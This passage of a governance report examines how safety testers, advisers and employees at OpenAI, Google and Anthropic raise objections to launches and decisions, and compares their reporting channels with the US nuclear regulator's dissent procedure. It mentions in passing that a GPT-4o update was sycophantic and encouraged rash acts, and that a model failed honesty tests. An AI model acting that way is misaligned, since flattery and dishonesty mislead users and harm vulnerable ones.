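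OpenAI also promised to change its review so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, though OpenAI did not say who. Testers who had doubts would still have to convince whoever gave that approval.

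The designers who raised the concern were not strictly safety staff, and the harm they had sensed fell outside OpenAI's main safety rules. The company had published its current Preparedness Framework nine days before the release began, but a chatbot that encourages an unhappy person to do something rash falls far below the framework's threshold for severe harm. The testers therefore had no written rule to cite.

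### Outside advisers and sexual content in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica. That month the company also announced a group of outside researchers to advise it on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The council's members were not employees, but like safety staff, they could object to a launch while someone else made the decision.

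OpenAI first planned to release ChatGPT's "adult mode" at the start of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the feature would allow sexual conversation in text but no explicit images, audio or video. When the company briefed its council of wellbeing advisors in January, the members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

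By then, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. Futurism reports that Altman's public promise also surprised many of the company's own staff and executives. Advisers who learn of a plan only after the chief executive has announced it have to ask the company to back down publicly, and objecting would probably have been easier in September.

But OpenAI postponed the launch in March. According to Futurism, the company said other products had priority. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, citing the Journal, instead attributes the delay to resistance from the advisers. The company was also struggling with an age-detection system that made too many mistakes. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper,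 said that the project had no launch date and that the old restrictions still applied.

The council got roughly the outcome it wanted, but it is unclear why. OpenAI may have been short of engineers, or it may have given the feature a low priority partly because everyone it consulted disliked it. The unreliable age checks may have mattered more than the council's vote, because they turned one of its objections into a fault that engineers could measure. OpenAI has postponed the feature without ruling it out, and the advisers cannot stop the company from reviving it.

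### The Tumbler Ridge warning

Although the Tumbler Ridge case concerned a ChatGPT user rather than a launch, OpenAI's investigators were in a similar position to its model testers. The investigators could recommend calling the police, but by most accounts someone else had the authority to decide.

In June 2025 an automated system flagged an account for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

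The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the conversations in 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, some of them urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Company leaders decided against it, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But Fortune (2026) summarised the Journal's report differently, saying that the employees debated the question and decided themselves not to alert anyone. In that account, the staff made the wrong decision themselves and were not overruled.

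Victims and witnesses have since sued OpenAI and Altman, filing seven suits in April and thirty more on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team saw "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. According to the complaints described by Claims Journal (2026), leaders vetoed this and only deactivated the account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

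Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role. The remarks Bond quotes do not establish whether the investigators recommended a referral.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had not referred the account to the police because reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since loosened those rules, because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police, as some employees had wanted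 to do.

It is unclear when the standard changed. O'Leary's letter dates some of the work to "several months ago", and Global News asked for exact dates after OpenAI had left similar questions unanswered. If the standard changed before February, reviewing accounts OpenAI had already closed might have led to a referral in time. When a rule changes, staff have good reason to repeat advice that leaders rejected under the old rule, but they can do so only if someone remembers the case.

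More evidence may come out in court. In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the suits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 8 December, the judge ordered the release of most of the conversations, except material on weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Readers will be able to judge how alarming the messages were, but they won't see what the staff said about them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and the company is contesting that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

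### When doubt counts in favour of caution

OpenAI has at times acted cautiously before anything went wrong. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company reports that it treated models as past a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule this out.

Some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model could do the same damage in the real world. A low score isn't final either, since users may later find better tools and prompts that get more out of the same model. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Experts can disagree about the wide range of results between a clear pass and proof of danger, and in these cases OpenAI assumed the more dangerous interpretation was correct.

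Safety staff probably argued for some of those decisions. OpenAI draws on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts when it writes down why it considers a model's risk acceptable. But the framework does not identify who proposed the precaution for each model, and the leaders may not have needed persuading. The precaution was also relatively easy to accept, since OpenAI can still launch a model it treats as High if it adds stronger safeguards.

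For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI required anyone who wanted lighter safeguards to show that the model was below the threshold. In the two cases that ended badly, the people giving the warning had to prove there was a problem. OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite testers' unease because they could not say what was wrong. It stayed silent about a violent user, despite investigators' worries, because the conversations did not show an imminent plan.

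After each failure, OpenAI made its rule somewhat more cautious. It accepted testers' judgement as grounds to block a launch, and it stopped expecting a user to spell out the target, means and timing. It would be a mistake to report every dark conversation to the police, because many harmless people would be exposed to investigation and some users in distress would stop talking about it. O'Leary's letter mentions users' privacy for this reason. Extra safeguards on a model also have drawbacks, but they are easier to reverse than a police report.

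### Does advice need a measured result or a sympathetic leader?

Advice may work only when it rests on a measured result tied to a written threshold. Two cases fit this explanation well. GPT-4o's testers had neither, and their advice did not prevail. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI called off the model's October 2026 launch after it failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty.

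The precautionary decisions fit this explanation less well. OpenAI had a written threshold, but it took precautions without a result showing that the model had crossed it. Tumbler Ridge is even harder to explain this way, because the written threshold there worked against the people who wanted to act. With a rule, a manager could answer that the messages did not meet it instead of having to decide whether they were frightening enough. Thresholds help safety staff only if whoever writes them has thought about the uncertain cases.

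The rival explanation is that advice works when leaders already agree with it. In the worked example at the start of the report, leaders who value a safeguard at more than it costs need no threat, and presumably little advice. This explanation is hard to test because outsiders usually infer what leaders wanted from what they did. If leaders accept a recommendation, outsiders can always suppose they were already sympathetic to it, so no case could count against the explanation.

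A fair test needs a case where the leader's view was on record before the advice arrived, such as OpenAI's adult mode. Altman had publicly backed the idea, every member of the council opposed it, and OpenAI kept to its plan even as the date slipped. This supports the second explanation, but only weakly, because the feature still hasn't launched. The GPT-4o update suggests otherwise. The leadership wanted it enough to overrule the testers, but dropped it within days of its release, when evidence from public use changed their minds.

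The two explanations overlap, because a written threshold is an agreement that leaders made earlier. When OpenAI's leaders accepted that a High model needs stronger safeguards, they did not know which product the rule would delay or what a competitor would be releasing that week. A tester who later shows that a model may have crossed the threshold is asking them to keep that agreement. The designers who disliked GPT-4o's new manner were asking for a new decision when the update was ready to launch and users seemed to like it. Safety staff may therefore achieve more by arguing early about what the rules should require than by making the same argument just before a launch.

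## What does putting an objection on record achieve?

The testers who found GPT-4o's new manner slightly off gave OpenAI little to respond to, because they hadn't explicitly named the problem. A written objection records what someone believed and when, and it can include a request for a specific decision. How much the recipient has to do in response depends on the kind of document.

In a negative risk assessment, the staff who carry out the ordinary review before a launch write that the product isn't ready. The decision-maker is expected to consider this but can usually launch the product anyway.

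The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets employees attach a dissent, called a non-concurrence, to a decision when they disagree with a document that colleagues are about to approve. According to NRC slides, this is meant to ensure that managers hear, understand and consider the differing view. The NRC also gives its reasons for the outcome.

A noncompliance report is a formal claim that the company has broken its own safety framework. The recipient has to find out whether the claim is true, which is a greater duty than reading an assessment. But the duty covers only whether someone broke a rule, so it doesn't address a launch that follows every rule but is still unwise.

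### The Bard risk assessment

In 2020 Google decided that Meena, an early chatbot, was too risky to release. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and became more willing to take risks. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a meeting that December led by Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles. Google scored its products on readiness for launch, and Gennai said at the meeting that engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety but that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness.

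Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met the research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which reprints a New York Times report, quotes a recording in which Gennai recalled Walker's message: "This is the company priority."

Employees then tried the new chatbot, Bard. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving tips could kill someone. In February an employee used an internal message group to plead with the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong. But nobody has to reply to a post like this, however many people read it.

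In March two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted a formal risk evaluation and recommended blocking Bard's launch. According to two people who spoke to the Times, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks.

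Gennai also told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, and said it had kept the release limited because of these internal debates.

The two accounts agree that Gennai changed the evaluation before senior leaders saw the result. In her quoted replies, she doesn't deny removing the recommendation, and if she thought reviewers shouldn't make one, that would explain why she did. The accounts differ on whether she made the risks look smaller, which outsiders can't settle without both versions of the document.

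The leaders who approved the launch may never have learned that the reviewers wanted to stop it. A list of risks doesn't convey this, since a reader can assume its author considered the risks manageable. Google could have avoided the problem by sending the original evaluation along with Gennai's version. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of the NRC's dissent procedures, describes a stronger rule at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, where a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why.

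Google's ethics reviewers also had little formal standing. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics and in Google's cloud business. The case predates Google DeepMind and its Launch Review forum, so it isn't evidence of how that forum treats a negative assessment today.

### How Anthropic handles reports that it broke its rules

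Anthropic first published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. According to the company's update log, Anthropic (2026) gave staff a revised version in February and posted it publicly on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets out what the company must do with a report.

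Suppose an engineer discovers that a safeguard has been switched off for a month, although Anthropic described it as active in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic publishes these assessments of its models every three to six months. It has promised either to keep its practices in line with them or to track and report noteworthy deviations. If it has done neither, the engineer can report a breach of that promise.

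The engineer can file the report anonymously or by name. Anthropic used an outside service called NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary on the December version of the policy by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. The policy was written for employees and board members, and seemed to let research partners and outside evaluators use the channel too.

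Reports usually go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who in December 2025 was still Jared Kaplan. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, taking proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated, and documenting the report and its findings, but it doesn't set a deadline in days.

The RSO also approves launches and decides how to interpret the policy. An employee who thinks a launch broke the rules may be complaining to one of the two people who approved it. But Anthropic lets staff send any report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO, and if the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

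Under the December policy, reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She is the chief executive's sister and has sat on the board herself, so the newer commitment doesn't guarantee a more independent recipient. It is also unclear whether approving a disputed launch would count as the RSO's "conduct".

The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. These rules work better for a lasting problem, like the disabled safeguard, than for a dispute over an imminent launch. If an employee files a report two weeks before a launch and the investigation is still open on launch day, the probability that a quarterly update falls within those two weeks is 2/13, or about 0.15. If the board would want to act with probability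 0.4, as in the worked example at the start of this report, the probability of an override is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. The leadership in that example added the safeguard only if this probability was above 0.1, so it would not add it here.

The policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 Anthropic handled other misconduct under separate, unpublished policies. An employee who simply thinks a launch is a mistake has no breach to report, but can give critical feedback on the draft Risk Report, which Anthropic requests from staff for each report. This comes close to attaching a dissent, because the feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the final decision, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

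Directors receive the feedback as well as the finished report, which guards against what reportedly happened at Google. However, the policy doesn't require anyone to answer the feedback. Directors also receive it only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report, whereas under the 2024 policy they learned of a decision to launch before the launch went ahead. Anthropic doesn't issue a Risk Report for every new model, so a criticism could reach the board well after the launch it concerns.

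When AIWI wrote about Anthropic's reporting channel, the company had published no regular figures on its use, although it had informally shared some information in a review with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's own list of shortfalls from the policy's first year gives some idea of what breaches look like. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

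Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. This may have been sensible, because the extra days had produced better tests, but it also shows that a company can resolve a breach by relaxing the rule. A noncompliance report can't prevent this, though Anthropic's board still has to approve such changes.

### OpenAI's and Google's channels

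OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The version dated 12 January 2026 covers much more than Anthropic's noncompliance policy (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report any good-faith concern that a model might harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. They can go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

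OpenAI's Compliance team reviews a safety concern with subject experts to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may then pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They may also conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people were involved. The review can end there even if the decision was bad. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. It tells the employee when the review is over but sets no deadline.

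OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more firmly. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days, appoints an investigator if the allegation is credible, and normally provides an update within 30 days. It classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. A report that a team skipped a required test should therefore lead to an investigation if the team did so on purpose, but might lead only to a review if the team forgot, and the person reporting will often not know which happened.

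AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. But AIWI found no appeal for employees who disagree with the outcome, no direct route to the board committee, and no regular reporting on how staff use the system. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may provide both in practice, but AIWI found no explicit commitment to either in the policy.

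In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind among the companies that had not yet published a whistleblowing policy. DeepMind's staff may have a good internal channel, but outsiders can't check what the person who receives a report must do.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a government agency and doesn't sell anything, but its engineers have a similar problem to AI safety staff. They can't overrule their managers, even when they think the managers are approving something dangerous. They can file a non-concurrence while a document is still in draft, or a differing professional opinion once the agency has settled its position. A directive from the NRC (2023) set out the steps and target times for differing professional opinions.

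1. Submission: the employee describes the agency's position, the disagreement and the likely consequences of ignoring it, and can suggest reviewers. The employee should normally have tried informal discussion first.
2. Screening: a programme manager decides within 10 business days whether to accept the case. A further 10 are available for settling it informally.
3. Panel: the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, within 10 business days. One comes from the employee's list if there is one.
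4. Report: the panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
5. Decision: a senior manager, usually the head of the office where the disputed document originated, gives a written decision with reasons within 30 business days.
6. Appeal: the employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official. The target for resolving the appeal is 77 business days.

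The first five steps add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. An employee who loses and appeals on the last permitted day could wait more than ten months for a final answer, even if everyone meets their targets. Managers can act sooner if the issue appears to be an immediate danger to public health or safety.

The NRC has since tried to speed up its dissent procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported on 6 March that the agency was revising them, partly because a law directs it to keep any effect on schedules in proportion to the safety issue. Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the article gives the new target as 11 to 15. An AI company could plausibly wait two or three weeks before a launch, but few would wait 27 weeks.

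Several of the rules protect the objection from the managers whose position it disputes. Panel members should have no authority over the employee and, where possible, should not have helped form that position. The panel also has to ignore the employee's possible motives. The employee reviews the summary of the issues, which would make it harder for a manager to change the objection unnoticed. The papers go into a permanent file, which the employee can ask the agency to make public.

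Management still makes the decision, since the panel's recommendations aren't binding, and an employee who loses has to carry out the resulting work. Management can also influence who sits on the panel. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the agency, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The NRC had granted a request to let the plant run for up to 62 days with one emergency diesel generator out of service. The dissenter, Pruett, got one of his candidates onto the panel, but management chose the other three members, and the majority sided with management. The panel still made 18 observations about how the agency had reached its decision, and recommended clearer guidance for similar requests if they became more common.

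Harrison's 2018 review gives no success rate for dissents. Harrison cautions against judging the procedures by the number of filings, because more filings might mean either that managers are making worse decisions or that employees have come to trust the process. The review compared the NRC with NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, and found that the other three agencies measured their own dissent procedures only through staff surveys.

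Many of the people Harrison interviewed agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard and answered. That is reasonable for an agency that wants its engineers to keep speaking up, though it is less reassuring to an engineer who believes a plant is unsafe.

The AI companies' channels allow anonymous reports and have fewer steps, but they lack most of the features of the NRC's process that require someone to respond to the substance of an objection. The NRC column below is based on the 2023 directive.

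| Feature | NRC differing professional opinion | Anthropic noncompliance report | OpenAI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can challenge | An established technical, legal or policy position | A possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology |
| Who examines it | A panel, normally of three, outside the employee's line of authority | The RSO or another executive; a board member among the recipients if the report concerns the RSO | The Compliance team with subject experts |
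| Time limit | 135 business days, as a target | "Promptly" | None |
| Written reasons | Yes, addressed to the employee | Anthropic documents its findings | Notice that the review has ended |
| Appeal | Yes, to the top staff official or the Commission | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
| Who hears at the top | The official or body that decides the appeal | The board, every quarter or promptly if the breach is serious | The board committee, if Compliance decides to escalate |

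### Records as evidence

A written objection can matter most after something has gone wrong. In the Tumbler Ridge case, accounts still conflict over who at OpenAI decided not to call the police. A dated memo stating the investigators' recommendation, with a reply from whoever rejected it, would probably settle the matter. A board investigating a failed launch could use such a record to see what the executives knew when they decided.

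The prospect of such an inquiry may also influence a decision beforehand. An executive who has received a written warning can't later claim that nobody saw the problem coming. In the worked example, the record raises the executive's expected loss from refusing a safeguard, even if the board does nothing before the launch. But the effect depends on someone eventually reading the record. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out invoking attorney-client privilege, which could keep internal discussions of a report out of court.

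Executives who worry about written warnings may also discourage people from writing them. Bloomberg reported that Google had placed new restrictions on the internal mailing lists and channels where employees once voiced doubts. The stated aim was to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw the restrictions as a way of policing speech. Ethics staff also said speaking up had become futile. Harrison treats this kind of discouragement as a failure of the procedure, since a good objection can't improve a decision if its author chooses not to submit it.

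A noncompliance report has no force against a decision that the rules allow, however well the objection is documented. If OpenAI's chief executive launches a model whose safeguards the Safety Advisory Group found inadequate, the launch may well comply with the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An employee can report that these two skipped a required step, but has no breach to report if they followed every step and reached the wrong conclusion.

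Noncompliance reports are therefore most useful where the rules require a specific step that anyone can check. For example, Anthropic's board and the LTBT must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already pose. If the chief executive and the RSO relied on that argument without seeking approval, an employee could report the breach without proving that the model was dangerous. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report, so there is a fair chance that someone would notice. An OpenAI employee who saw the chief executive reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without telling the board would have no such breach to report. The employee could raise a safety concern, but the Compliance team would decide whether the board heard about it.

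## What happens when a concern reaches executives or the board?

A safety researcher whose manager rejects a warning can appeal to the chief executive and then to the board of directors. The chief executive will often know about the dispute already, but the directors may not, because most of what they know about the company's daily work comes from the executives they oversee. Executives can relay a complaint about a product team, but a complaint about the chief executive has to reach the board another way.

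A second route to the board can change whether the leadership adds a safeguard. In the worked example at the start of the report, staff had no direct route to the board. The board had a 0.2 probability of hearing the concern in time and, if it did, a 0.4 probability of overriding the leadership. The overall probability of an override was therefore 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, too low for the leadership to add the safeguard. Suppose staff also have a direct line to a director, which works in time with probability 0.3, independently of the official channel. The board then hears in time with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The probability of an override rises to 0.44 × 0.4, or about 0.18, and the leadership adds the safeguard.

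In the best-documented appeal of this kind, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a competitor. Musk claimed that Altman and others had abandoned the company's nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, Musk's lawyers had reason to choose witnesses and questions that would make Altman look bad, but the witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them too. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge followed its advisory verdict. The jury did not decide who was right about the events of 2023. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)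 reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

### What OpenAI's directors say they weren't told

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit in November 2018. She testified that she was cautiously optimistic at first because OpenAI's structure was designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the leadership kept the board informed, and McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

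The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the simplest example. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then on OpenAI's board, said in a 2024 interview that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She testified in 2026 that executives routinely left directors uninformed about major developments (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence alone would carry less weight, but Toner had given the same account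 two years before the trial.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, answered Toner in 2024. In their reply, quoted in the online discussion *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, they described ChatGPT as a research project. OpenAI had built it on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. This fairly answers any suggestion that OpenAI released a dangerous new model behind the board's back, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim about how the directors found out. If executives tell the board only about launches they consider important, the board will miss the ones whose importance executives underestimate, and ChatGPT turned out to be the most important product OpenAI had released.

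The allegations about GPT-4 are closer to the work of safety staff. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint safety committee. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. In Hagey's account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to Altman's removal.

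An employee who knew about the Indian test and assumed the directors did too would have seen no reason to write to them, and the directors had no reason to ask about a test they had never heard of.

The directors' other grievances had less to do with safety. For example, they were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. At the trial, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). This general denial could be true even if the directors were right about each fact. An executive can leave a board badly informed through haste or optimism as well as on purpose, and directors trying to oversee a launch face much the same problem either way.

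### The evidence Murati and Sutskever gave the board

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, first took her complaints to Altman. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she wrote that constant panic over projects and goals was creating chaos. She asked him to raise his concerns with her directly so that she wouldn't hear them from others (Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). This resolved little, and a memo later sent to the board included a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback".

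Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was both its chief scientist and a director, wrote the memo. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he hadn't thought it feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Someone worried about a launch in two weeks can't wait for the board's membership to change.

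By the autumn of 2023, six directors remained. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked for the company. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, were independent of it. These three needed Sutskever's vote to form a majority and remove Altman. Sutskever had raised concerns himself, but he also held a deciding vote on the board, which no safety researcher has.

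Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). After several conversations, one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever wanted the directors to know about the behaviour and thought they should dismiss Altman.

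Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." If Sutskever was right, an open appeal would have failed before the directors could consider it.

Secrecy also made the evidence harder to check. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One passage claimed that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to any of the people the memo named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever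 didn't know whether anyone had followed up.

The independent directors also talked to Murati themselves, and Toner said those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. Where the memo relied on Murati, its author was largely repeating her account, though the directors may have felt that two senior executives had independently confirmed each other's stories.

Sutskever's memo said Altman had lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion of the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Kwon was another executive, and the model was GPT-4 Turbo. In her deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a model to bypass the board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. But Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review,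 or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is sworn evidence that Altman misled her about a safety procedure, but Sutskever's memo doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped the procedure.

Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness, to assume that Altman had released the model without review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. On that view, an employee who reports a skipped review shouldn't also have to prove that the model was dangerous. The standard is demanding, and a board can apply it only after finding out what happened.

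Ordinary employees can try to reach directors without an intermediary on the board like Sutskever, as the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did with a memo about security before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. But they have less opportunity than a director does, and even Sutskever interacted infrequently with his fellow directors Toner and McCauley during 2023. He saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

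### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. In their public announcement the next day, they gave little explanation beyond saying that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

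Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, but hundreds of them campaigned online for Altman's return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at a new subsidiary. Within days, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and take the offer. They said the way the board had removed Altman had jeopardised their work and undermined the company's mission.

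Albert Hirschman observed that complaints carry more weight when the speaker might leave. Here, that worked in favour of the chief executive. Microsoft's offer made leaving unusually easy, because employees could keep their colleagues, their boss and probably much of their research. A few safety researchers who threaten to resign over a launch have no such offer, and the company can carry on without them.

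Murati's position changed during the weekend, at least in public. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman texted her at around 2:30 on Monday morning to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch. Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter.

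Toner found Murati "remarkably passive" after the removal. Murati had told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could make the decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her staff about the evidence she had provided, but that she didn't realize how much influence she had.

Toner's criticism is understandable, but Murati had never asked the board to remove Altman. She seems to have wanted him to manage better. An employee who brings evidence to a board gives up control over what the board does with it. The directors couldn't easily publish their reasons without exposing Murati as a source, and she hadn't agreed to defend the decision. If they had asked her beforehand what she would say in public, they might have found out how little support they had.

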